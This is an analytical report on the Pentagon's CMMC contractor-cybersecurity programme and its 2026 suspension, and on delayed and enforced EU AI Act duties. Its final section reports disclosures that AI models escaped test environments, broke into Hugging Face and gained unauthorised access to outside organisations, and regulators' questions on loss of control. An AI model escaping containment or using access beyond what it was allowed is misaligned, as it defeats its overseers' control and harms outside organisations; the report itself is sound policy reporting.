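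The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. In 2022, when the duty was five years old, the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation. If those ten were a random sample, the true share of violators would very probably be above 74%, since a lower share would produce ten out of ten less than one time in twenty. But the sample was probably not random, and a contractor could be in violation by missing a single requirement.

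Since late 2020 contractors have also had to score themselves and post the result in a Pentagon database, where buyers can see it. A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each unmet requirement, depending on how serious the gap is. The lowest possible score is −203.

Contractors that misreport their scores face legal risk mainly under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes false claims to get paid. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced that MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, would pay $4.6 million. The company had reported a score of 104 in January 2021. A consultant told it in July 2022 that the real score was −142, but it didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received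 a government subpoena. Later in 2025 the research arm of Georgia Tech paid $875,000 to settle a case in which the government alleged that a score of 98 described a computing environment that did not exist.

These settlements show how wrong a score can be, but not how many scores are wrong. They also show that the penalty can be large compared with the cost of complying. But a penalty deters contractors only if they think there is a real chance that someone will check their scores, and for most of this period very few people were checking.

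The best recent figures on scores come from a May 2026 survey of 302 contractors by Merrill Research for CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services to defence contractors. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports an average self-reported score of 51, up from 33 in 2025, which was the first positive average in the survey's history. A score of zero means that a contractor is missing at least 22 requirements, even if every gap is of the most serious kind, and a score of 51 means that it is missing at least 12.

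The share of contractors who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell to 65%, from 89% in 2025 and 94% in 2024. The 24-point drop since 2025 is far too big to be chance in samples of about this size, although different kinds of firms may have answered each year. Only 1% thought they were completely prepared for certification, the same as in the previous survey.

There are two plausible reasons why scores rose while confidence fell. In May the contractors still expected outside assessors in November, which gave them good reason to recheck their answers. If so, the lower confidence is a good sign and the scores are becoming more accurate. Alternatively, firms may have inflated their scores, because since November 2025 some contracts have been open only to bidders that posted a score. A self-assessed firm needs at least 88 points for even "conditional" status, according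 to BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension*, so a firm scoring in the fifties has a strong incentive to claim about 30 more. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, but respondents also reported adopting more security tools, which suggests that part of the rise is real.

CyberSheath earns money when contractors worry about their scores, and nobody verified the survey answers. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) covered this survey together with one by another vendor, Kiteworks. The wording of the questions also matters, because contractors can evidently feel more confident about CMMC in general and less confident about their own scores.

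### Three levels and four phases

In a 2019 law, Congress told the Pentagon to develop a consistent way to strengthen contractors' security. The Pentagon established the first version of CMMC in 2020, but contractors objected to its cost and complexity. The Pentagon announced a simpler version in November 2021 and finished the rule in October 2024. The new version has three levels, and the sensitivity of the data in a contract determines which one applies.

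| Level | Data the contractor handles | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information that is not for public release | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The contractor or, for defence-related CUI, an outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | CUI tied to critical programmes | 110 plus 24 more | A Pentagon assessment centre, every three years |

At Levels 2 and 3 the contractor must also affirm every year that it still complies. Verizon found that many businesses certified for payment card security had lapsed within months of an assessment, and a CMMC certificate lasts three times as long as theirs. For most of that time, a Level 2 certificate depends on the firm's own word, as the self-reported scores did.

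The Pentagon planned to introduce the levels over three years.

| Phase | Start date | What it adds | Status after July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 | In force |
| II | 10 November 2026 | Outside assessments at Level 2 | Suspended |
| III | 10 November 2027 | Government assessments at Level 3 | Suspended |
| IV | 10 November 2028 | CMMC in all covered contracts | Suspended |

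The staging gave contractors time to prepare and the assessment industry time to grow. It also gave the Pentagon's programme managers, who decide which level a contract needs, time to learn the system, but they seem to have made little use of it. Programme officials wanted 70% of the relevant staff, which GAO puts at about 113,000 people, to take an introductory online course within a year of the start. By September 2025, two months before Phase I, 267 had finished it.

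Contractors also made limited use of some of the free help. The National Security Agency offers them free threat intelligence and tools, but only about 1,600 of the 200,000 contractors, under 1%, had signed up by August 2025. A separate Pentagon programme that trains and advises small firms had 21,535 participants.

### Who accredits the assessors and who pays them

A private organisation called The Cyber AB authorises the firms that carry out Level 2 assessments, known as C3PAOs (third-party assessment organisations), under a contract for which the Pentagon pays nothing. Each firm must first pass a Level 2 assessment of its own systems by the Pentagon's assessment centre. A subsidiary of The Cyber AB used to train and certify the individual assessors, and in December 2025 The Cyber AB announced that ISACA, a professional association, would take over.

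The contractor pays the assessor, the same arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat, although CMMC has some extra safeguards. The government has examined every assessment firm's own security, and The Cyber AB enforces a code of conduct for assessors. Nobody has yet measured how accurate the certificates are, which would require independent re-checks of firms that have already passed.

The Pentagon declined contractors' request for a promise to reimburse repeat assessments. Firms on cost-reimbursement contracts may be able to pass on some of the expense, but those on fixed-price contracts have to build it into future bids, which they may lose. CSIS points out that this favours companies that already hold defence contracts, because a newcomer has to pay for the systems and the assessment before it can compete for its first award.

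### How long the queue would take

By December 2025 The Cyber AB had authorised 92 assessment firms. Another 14 had passed the government's check and were waiting for authorisation, and 14 more were waiting for the check. Of the 633 certified assessors, 290 had the experience required to lead a team, which includes five years in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit. A further 1,339 people held a lower certificate that lets them help under an assessor's supervision.

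Demand is less certain. The usual estimate is that about 80,000 firms, or two in five Pentagon suppliers, would need an outside Level 2 assessment. That is about 870 for each authorised assessment firm.

To estimate how long the first round would take, suppose that every team needs one lead assessor and that all 633 assessors do nothing else. The number of teams T is then whichever is smaller, 290 or 633 divided by the team size. If each team completes a assessments a year, the time to assess N firms is

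$$\text{years} = \frac{N}{T \times a}$$

The table uses N = 80,000 and assumed rates of 6 to 24 assessments a year.

| Assessors per team | Number of teams | Years at 6 a year | Years at 12 a year | Years at 24 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 290 | 46 | 23 | 11 |
| 3 | 211 | 63 | 32 | 16 |
| 4 | 158 | 84 | 42 | 21 |

With three-person teams that finish one assessment a month, the first round would take 32 years. If all 28 firms in the pipeline opened and hired at the same rate as existing firms, it would take 24 years. The 1,339 less qualified people could help fill larger teams, but there could still be no more than 290 teams because each needs a lead. At these speeds, the December 2025 workforce would therefore need about 11 years at best.

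Those figures are too optimistic because certificates expire after three years. Keeping 80,000 firms certified takes about 26,700 assessments a year. The three-person teams in the example could manage about 2,500, enough to keep some 7,600 firms certified at any one time. Covering all 80,000 would take roughly 6,700 assessors, more than ten times the number available. Even the fastest case in the table would need nearly four times the number of lead assessors available. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports that experts told the news site ExecutiveGov the Pentagon needed thousands of assessors instead of around a hundred.

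Demand would have arrived over time, not all at once as the calculation assumes, because Phase II applied to new contracts as they came up and a firm needed a certificate only when it wanted one of them. But even if only one firm in ten had needed a certificate in the first year, that would have been 8,000 assessments, more than the supply in any of the table's cases.

Even if the number of assessors had doubled every year from December 2025, and each three-person team had done one assessment a month, the first round would not have ended until early 2031, more than two years after Phase IV was supposed to make certificates universal. Doubling five times in a row would also have been hard, because leading an assessment takes years of experience.

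The fees may not attract enough people either. The Pentagon estimated that a small company would pay its assessment firm about $31,000. At one assessment a month, a three-person team would bring in $372,000 a year, or $124,000 for each assessor, before the firm pays for management, insurance and its own security. Experienced security staff can often earn that much elsewhere. Larger clients pay more, and a fast team earns more, but in general, attracting enough assessors would require higher fees or quicker assessments. Higher fees would strengthen the complaint about costs to small companies, and quicker assessments would probably be less thorough.

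### GAO's warning and the July suspension

In March 2026 GAO warned the Pentagon about this problem. The programme relied on private firms to build enough capacity, and officials had no plan in case they didn't. The officials told GAO that such factors were outside the department's control and that they hadn't known they needed to document them. They thought they could manage the risk with waivers, which senior buyers had been able to grant since January 2025.

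GAO did not think waivers would solve the shortage of assessors. Under the Pentagon's memo, a waiver would not be appropriate for work that only contractors with security clearance can do, so their subcontractors would still need certificates however long the queue was. If buyers granted waivers often, the programme would no longer serve its purpose of verifying that companies had met the requirements. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to assess these risks and plan for them.

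On 13 July 2026, 120 days before Phase II was due to begin, the Pentagon suspended it along with every later milestone. In the announcement, Michael Duffey, the official in charge of buying, said the decision removed "paralyzing costs" while keeping a strict security baseline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) quotes another official reason, "severe shortages in third-party assessment". GAO had warned of this shortage about four months earlier.

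The suspension took effect at once. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) told clients that buyers had to drop the third-party requirement from active solicitations and contracts. Some offices had added it before the November date. Phase I stayed in force, so contractors still had to assess themselves and post their scores. The Pentagon could still send its own assessors to selected firms. The Pentagon would not grant waivers during the review, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*.

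### Why one estimate is nearly six times the other

Both sides of the argument about cost use official figures. The Pentagon estimated that a first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost a small company about $102,000, including a $31,000 fee, with the rest going to the company's own time and preparing documents and evidence. The Small Business Administration (SBA) estimated that costs could reach about $594,000.

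The two agencies' estimates cover different costs. The Pentagon assumed that the company already met the 110 requirements, because its contracts had required it to since 2017. It therefore left out new systems, encryption, security staff and anything else needed to fix a weak network. The SBA's figure covers total costs and is a maximum, while the Pentagon's is an estimate for an ordinary small company. Subtracting one from the other would therefore overstate the typical cost of fixing a network. But at the SBA's maximum, the assessor's fee is only about 5% of the total.

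Reports of the suspension were often unclear about this. Washington Technology's *CMMC suspension caught industry off guard, but the reasons did not* (2026) said a third-party assessment can cost $600,000. A reader would conclude that assessors charge that much and that removing them would save that money.

The pause does not change the 110 requirements. A company that already meets them saves up to $102,000 by skipping the assessment, and less if it has already done the preparation. Contracts still oblige other companies to make the necessary repairs, so they save the larger cost of those repairs only by continuing to break the requirements. The pause makes that easier because an outside check is now unlikely.

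CyberSheath's survey also gives some reason to doubt that money is the main obstacle. Contractors reported spending an average of $155,204 a year on compliance, 53% called their budget "just right" and 24% said it was more than enough. But the average may not reflect the situation of small machine shops that cannot afford to comply, and the survey would not include firms that had already left the defence market.

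Small companies did have a specific grievance. The Pentagon had expected most of them to need only Level 1, because they do not handle CUI. But the large contractors that hire them often demanded Level 2 in case they needed to share CUI later. This precaution costs the large contractor little, since the subcontractor pays for the assessment. A supplier that makes brackets and never sees sensitive data could end up paying for Level 2.

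### Over 1,100 responses and a list of options

The Pentagon gave a CMMC Reform Task Force 60 days to review the programme and asked industry for comments by 14 August. The task force first met on 16 July. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) reported that it drew on several Pentagon offices, the SBA and the White House, and that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, would not name its members.

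Davies said in September that over 1,100 responses had arrived, totalling more than 10,000 pages, and that more than half of the respondents favoured the pause and some reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). That is a fairly weak majority for a consultation of this kind, because the companies with the most to gain from a pause had the most reason to respond, and the department that ordered the pause counted the responses. Assessors, whose livelihoods the pause threatened, also responded and asked how the government would now prove that contractors were following its policies. Davies said the Pentagon still had to resolve that.

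In October, Federal News Network published a fuller account of the responses. It had obtained internal summaries of 997 of them, 509 from defence companies, and questioned whether the responses supported the official reasons for the pause. *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by Hive Systems, a security company that sells CMMC services, summarises the findings. Some respondents complained about the price of assessments, but respondents also often pointed to software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty about which information they had to protect. Most of these are costs of meeting the standard, whoever checks compliance.

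The confusion about CUI starts with the Pentagon, whose own staff mark documents inconsistently, so a contractor may not know which files count. A contractor that counts too many pays more because the assessment covers more computers and staff, while one that counts too few breaks the rule. Davies' office has acknowledged that respondents saw marking as a main operational problem. Clearer marking would reduce costs for everybody without weakening the standard.

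Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on 27 October that the task force had set out short- and medium-term steps. According to Hive Systems, these were:

- clearer guidance for assessors, better marking of CUI and clearer rules on which systems an assessment covers
- credit for work a company has already done under other security frameworks
- different deadlines for fixing some gaps
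- a move to the newer third revision of the NIST standard
- possibly, a restart of Phase II with a narrower scope

The Pentagon had approved none of these by the end of October. The original Phase II date, 10 November, then passed, and at the start of December 2026 the Pentagon did not appear to have announced a new one. Contractors were still under the Phase I rules.

Moving to the newer revision could also cause delays. NIST published it in May 2024, but CMMC still uses the second revision, from 2020. The bodies that train assessors told GAO that updating courses and exams could take up to a year after the rules are final. If the Pentagon switches standards when it restarts Phase II, the few existing assessors will need retraining just as demand for assessments rises.

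### Whether the pause was justified

The shortage of assessors is the best argument for the pause. If Phase II had started on time, the Pentagon would have had to choose between excluding capable suppliers that could not get an assessment appointment and granting waivers in bulk. Excluding them would have delayed weapons and spare parts, and would have shut out the suppliers at the back of the queue, who were not necessarily the least secure. Granting many waivers would have led contractors to conclude that the date did not matter.

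Davies added two criticisms of the design. An assessment shows a company's security at one moment, while attackers adapt constantly. CMMC also focuses on protecting data and does not cover factory machines, although a manufacturer whose production line stops cannot deliver anything. Both criticisms are fair, but neither is a reason to go without outside assessment in the meantime, because an annual self-assessment also shows only one moment and is done by the company itself.

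Universities also do research for the Pentagon, and their technology association, EDUCAUSE, asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the Pentagon's experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*). Flexible rules suit organisations with unusual networks, but they also make a self-reported score harder to dispute, which was a problem with the "reasonable and appropriate" measures in the US hospital rules.

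Opponents of the pause point to the record before CMMC. For eight years contractors had promised to meet the standard, and nearly every independent check found that they had not. CSIS adds that stolen weapons data does the same damage whether it comes from a small firm or a large one. Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer who led the early version of the programme, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this was not the moment to loosen the standard. She was defending her own work, but nine in ten of CyberSheath's respondents, who would have borne the costs, also supported a legal minimum standard for defence contractors. Supporting a minimum standard is a weaker commitment than supporting outside assessors, though, and the respondents were answering a company that sells compliance services.

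Alan Chvotkin, a government contracts lawyer, told Washington Technology that the Pentagon had always known about the burden and had decided that protection mattered more, but that "maybe the math is flipping". The change by July was mostly in the priority the Pentagon gave to buying quickly from new suppliers. Contractors' scores had risen, though fewer contractors trusted them, and the evidence about their security had not otherwise improved.

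The queue was so long that the Pentagon probably had to move the date for most firms, but it did not have to stop outside assessments altogether. On the assumptions used above, the existing assessors could have kept about 7,600 firms certified, nearly one in ten of the 80,000. A narrower Phase II could have started in November with the contractors whose data would do the most damage if exposed, then expanded as more assessors qualified. The task force's last option is similar.

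The Pentagon could also have used the same people to check self-reported scores at random. About 2,500 checks a year would give each of the 80,000 firms a roughly 3% chance of being checked each year, or 9% over three years. MORSECORP's settlement was more than seven times the SBA's highest cost estimate, so a 9% chance of a penalty that size has an expected cost of about $400,000. A firm whose repairs would cost less than that would do better to make them. However, 3% a year is far below the re-check rate in the Gujarat trial, and nobody knows whether it would be enough. Small firms would also face smaller settlements than MORSECORP's.

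### What early firms got for their money

DefenseScoop reported that some contractors were rushing to get assessed when the pause came, while others had put off acting because the programme had taken years to start. The date did slip, as those who waited had expected.

How much the early firms lost depends on what they bought. Firms that spent money on encryption, login controls and monitoring had to do that work anyway, and they now have better security and a score they can defend. Documents and evidence also keep most of their value, because firms must still post a score and affirm it. The assessment fee is most at risk. A certificate issued in June 2026 expires in June 2029. If Phase II restarted in November 2027, the certificate would have 19 of its 36 months left, about half of what the firm paid for. If Phase II never restarts, the firm has spent about $31,000 and considerable staff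 time on a document no rule requires, though a large contractor may still prefer a certified supplier.

Davies said that the early spending was not in vain, which is true of the security work but much less true of the assessment fee. SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) similarly advised firms that had not yet paid to delay the assessment but "not the readiness work". That is sensible for a single firm, but if every firm follows the advice, the assessors will have no customers.

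Early preparation also has legal value, which the pause may increase. Law360's *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* argues that contractors may now be more exposed under the False Claims Act. An outside assessor might have caught an inflated score while it was still a mistake the firm could fix, but without an assessment, the first outsider to examine the score may be a whistleblower's lawyer.

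In the timing model, the suspension raises the probability that firms assign to another postponement. It was the Pentagon's second major retreat, after the 2021 redesign, and it came in the same month that the EU postponed parts of the AI Act. A contractor that sees a new date for Phase II in 2027 will remember that firms that hurried in 2026 paid for a certificate that nobody was allowed to ask for.

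The assessment firms will also remember the suspension. Each of the 92 had to secure its own systems to Level 2, pass a government assessment and train staff before it could earn money from certifying others, and the Pentagon suspended the requirement just as demand was about to jump. Some firms were still carrying out assessments during the pause, according to BDO. Others will probably move their staff to different work, and anyone thinking of opening a new assessment firm has a good reason to wait until the rule is in force. If that happens, the Pentagon, which paused Phase II because there were too few assessors, will restart it with even fewer.

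## The EU AI Act: which dates held, which moved and what developers did

The EU postponed part of its AI Act in July 2026, partly because its system for approving outside assessors was running late, a reason much like the Pentagon's. Other parts kept their dates, including the duties on companies that train the most capable models. The Act therefore allows a comparison within one law between dates that moved and dates that held.

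The EU AI Act has two main sets of rules. One covers AI systems and depends on what people use them for. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or scores credit. The other covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. Providers must document these models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives cyberattacks, chemical and biological incidents and loss of control as examples of such harm. National authorities enforce most of the rules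 on systems, while the AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the rules on models.

### The dates as enacted and as amended

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The table compares its original dates with those in the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It also draws on the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's researchers last updated in October 2026.

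| Duty or power | Original date | Date since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models, new releases | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
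| Ban on AI "nudification" apps and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for most uses and by a year for products. The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the member states on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. For eight months, firms were preparing for a deadline that would probably move but was still legally in force.

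The amendments also weakened a duty that had already applied for almost 18 months. Since February 2025, firms that sell or use AI had been responsible for making sure their staff understood it. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but under the amended text they need not guarantee any specific level of it.

### Why the high-risk dates moved

EU lawmakers gave late technical standards as a main reason for the delay. A harmonised standard turns a broad legal duty, such as managing risk, into steps that an engineer can follow. A firm that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's two main standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first finished standard, on quality management, came out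 in October 2026, two months after the duties it supports were originally due to start. The European Parliament's researchers reported that the rest were still in development.

The system for approving outside assessors was also late. Only a notified body, an assessor that a member state has designated, can certify a high-risk system. As a stopgap, the amending law lets bodies that already certify products such as medical devices assess the AI in those products for 18 months, under certain conditions. That period ends in late January 2028, about six months before the duties on AI in products begin. Unless lawmakers extend it, these bodies will need a full designation under the AI Act by the time manufacturers have to comply.

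A shortage of assessors cannot explain the whole delay, though. Among the stand-alone high-risk uses, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, can require assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor. Companies that sell hiring or credit software assess their own systems. The shortage is therefore a decent reason to move the product date, but a poor one for most other uses, where missing standards matter more. Some product laws also let manufacturers avoid an outside assessor by following a harmonised standard, so when standards are missing, more manufacturers need one of the few assessors.

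National governments were late too. The Act's chapter on governance began to apply in August 2025, but a year later lawmakers still cited delays in creating national authorities as one reason for postponement. Governments had also been late with NIS2, a recent EU directive that extended cybersecurity duties to many more organisations. A directive generally binds firms only after each member state has written it into national law, and the deadline for NIS2 was 17 October 2024. Six weeks later, the Commission opened legal proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for not notifying it of complete laws, so at most four had met the deadline. In May 2025 it sent a second warning to 19 of them.

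A firm in a country that was late transposing NIS2 mostly had no new duty to meet. The AI Act is a regulation and applies directly, so in August 2026 a firm in a country that was late implementing it would still have had to comply, possibly with no authority to supervise it or answer its questions.

In July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year delay, or "clock-stop", to duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Agence Europe reported in *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* that the Commission declined at that stage. In November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said she was planning targeted amendments, as Kroet (2025) reported in *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty*. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an overview by a public policy professor,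 big technology companies also lobbied for more time, and most member states supported adjusting the timetable.

Lobbying alone probably didn't produce the delay, because the chief executives asked for relief on both sets of duties and the Commission offered a delay only for the set whose standards were missing. However, the duties on models were less than a month away when the letter appeared, which left little time to change the law. Late standards don't explain why the amendments also weakened the duty on staff training and simplified requirements for smaller firms, so pressure to cut the cost of regulation evidently contributed too.

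### Who gains from the delay

Supporters of the delay argue that a rule should not apply until it is clear what compliance requires. EU lawmakers warned that keeping the 2026 date would sharply raise costs and might lead countries to apply the rules differently. DORA offers some support for this argument, because financial firms received a key standard only weeks before its rules applied, and many of their first registers failed. If the AI Act had kept its 2026 date, a careful provider might have built a risk management system that year and then rebuilt it when the standard arrived.

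Opponents reply that the delay rewards firms that did nothing. They have a strong argument, because the amended Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start. Those systems must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except for systems for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

If one company starts selling software that ranks job applicants in November 2027 and a competitor does so in January 2028, the competitor must comply from the first day, but the earlier company need not comply until it significantly changes the design. Under the original date, both would have had to comply from the start. The postponement may therefore cancel the duty for systems launched between August 2026 and December 2027. In the timing model, cancellation is what makes waiting worthwhile, and here a firm can obtain it just by launching before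 the new date.

The exemption may not last long, because companies update software often, though this depends largely on which updates regulators treat as significant. But it gives firms a reason to avoid larger redesigns that might make a system safer. Lawmakers could have given firms more time without this side effect by keeping August 2026 as the cut-off for the exemption and requiring systems launched later to comply by December 2027.

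Some people who think the Act is too strict also dislike the postponement. Raposo, a legal scholar who objects to the Act's demands on high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU only gave itself more time.

The postponement may not give providers enough time. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. The first standard appeared 41 months after the Commission requested it, about 14 months before December 2027, and firms need time to apply a standard once it is published. A provider planning its budget today could sensibly allow for a second postponement, which gives it a reason to delay the work again.

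### The code that developers signed at the last minute

The duties on new general-purpose models began on time in August 2025, although the guidance for them was also late. The Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models by October 2026, and relied instead on a voluntary Code of Practice written by independent experts. The Code was due on 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties applied (Jackson, 2025, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*). The Commission published the template for the training-data summary on 24 July, nine days before the duties applied.

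The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to the few developers of the most advanced models and includes rules on outside evaluators. Signatories can demonstrate compliance by following the Code, which the Commission says will mean less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission had also promised signatories leniency in the first year. Signing does not give the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

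On 18 July, Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). On 31 July, Elon Musk's company xAI said it would sign only the safety chapter, objecting to the other two. On 1 August, one day before the duties applied, the Commission announced 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral (Kroet, 2025). TechInformed noted that no Chinese developer was on the list.

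The signatures bunched just before the deadline, much like the new privacy policies that websites published in the last month before the GDPR took effect. But companies could hardly have signed the finished Code before 10 July, so the bunching reflects the Commission's lateness more than the firms' procrastination. Meta refused to sign, but it is still bound by the Act and has to show in some other way that it complies.

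The Code later lost signatories, but none of them was a well-known model developer. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a page that the Commission keeps updating, listed 28 full signatories in April 2026. By September it listed 21, plus xAI for the safety chapter. Eight organisations had left and one had joined, while Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all remained. The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of the Code's reach. For safety, the Code needs to cover the few companies with the most capable models, and the main gaps there are Meta, the Chinese developers and the two chapters that xAI has not signed.

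By signing, a developer only promises to comply, and outsiders can check little of what it does afterwards because developers send most of the documents the Act requires to the AI Office or to business customers in confidence. One exception is the training-data summary, which the Act requires developers to publish. The AI Office spent the first year receiving information and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues about how developers assess and reduce serious risks. It has not published grades for those assessments.

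### Training-data summaries arrived with the power to fine

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty to publish a training-data summary began. Google's Gemini 3 followed in November, and Mistral's third generation of models around the start of December. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), by Open Future, a European group that campaigns for openness, found no meaningful summary for any of them. OpenAI and Google had published very brief descriptions of their training data in documents released with their models.

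Researchers in Dublin and at Mozilla then searched for every published summary. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that they had found five as of 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty began. They scored each one on 242 points, such as whether it was complete, easy to find and clear enough for a copyright holder to act on. Four passed, and Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. The best summary, for the Apertus model from the research project Swiss AI, earned top marks throughout.

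OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary that followed the template. The same researchers pointed out in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that if small teams could manage the task, well-funded companies could too, so cost is an unlikely explanation for the delay. They suggested that developers were exploiting the gap between August 2025, when the duty began to apply, and August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce it.

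Later events support them. On 7 August 2026, five days after that power began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries, up from five in January. Google, Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI were now among the publishers. Two counts cannot show whether the summaries appeared gradually over the seven months or in the last few weeks. Developers were also getting used to a new template, but they had it throughout the autumn of 2025, when most published nothing, and the main change in 2026 was the approach of fines.

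Most of the 38 summaries that the lab graded got a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness. The template asks which websites a developer's software has crawled, but no developer named specific sites. Many said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version, so nobody can look up what was in it. Some used phrases such as "may use" about filtering illegal content, which leave open whether they did it. Google published one document for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate ones that showed real differences between models. Some documents were so hard to find that the researchers came across them by accident.

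The lab also listed 20 models that it thought should have had a summary and didn't. OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. That may be lawful if Sol is a variation on Luna, because the Act does not always require a separate summary for a modified model. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer whose summary the lab found.

The compliance rate among models that already need a summary is probably lower than the two-thirds (39 of 59) implied by these figures. The count of 20 missing summaries leaves out models released before August 2025, which have until 2027, but the count of existing summaries includes them. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list, includes summaries for Microsoft's Phi-1 and Phi-2, which date from 2023. Microsoft's early summaries are a small case of anticipatory compliance, though an easy one, since few competitors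 would want to copy such old models.

The people who designed the scoring system also graded the summaries, and they want more disclosure. A C from them is not a legal finding, and the AI Office may accept less. Still, anyone can check that a list of websites is missing. The lab concluded that most providers were trying to tick boxes. The summaries look more like box-ticking than outright refusal, and they resemble the copied policies that auditors found at US health providers and German banks.

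### The first four months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and restrict the model on the EU market or withdraw it. The Commission said in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it would keep relying on dialogue first and use these powers where dialogue was not enough. Detailed rules for evaluating models and running proceedings that could end in a fine entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

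The AI Office is small for the task. Of its 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*), far fewer than the developers have on their own research teams. The Commission therefore plans to draw on a panel of scientists and on specialist safety firms (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). Bertuzzi also quoted Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, who feared that the US government would treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests.

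Within a month the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, without naming them. A spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a report by the news site Euractiv, describes the safety questions sent to selected developers of advanced models. The Commission asked how they protected their models from theft by people or other AI systems, what access they gave outside evaluators, whether they acted on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitored use after release. The training-data summaries contain little information about these practices.

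Two disclosures in July 2026 gave the requests some urgency. OpenAI said that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests meant to keep them away from real systems.

By October the AI Office had sent both companies requests about these incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office judged those documents insufficient. That judgment is the closest thing so far to an official verdict on a developer's safety documents under the Act, but it concerned how much the companies had disclosed, not whether they had broken a rule. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific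 panel to discuss loss of control.

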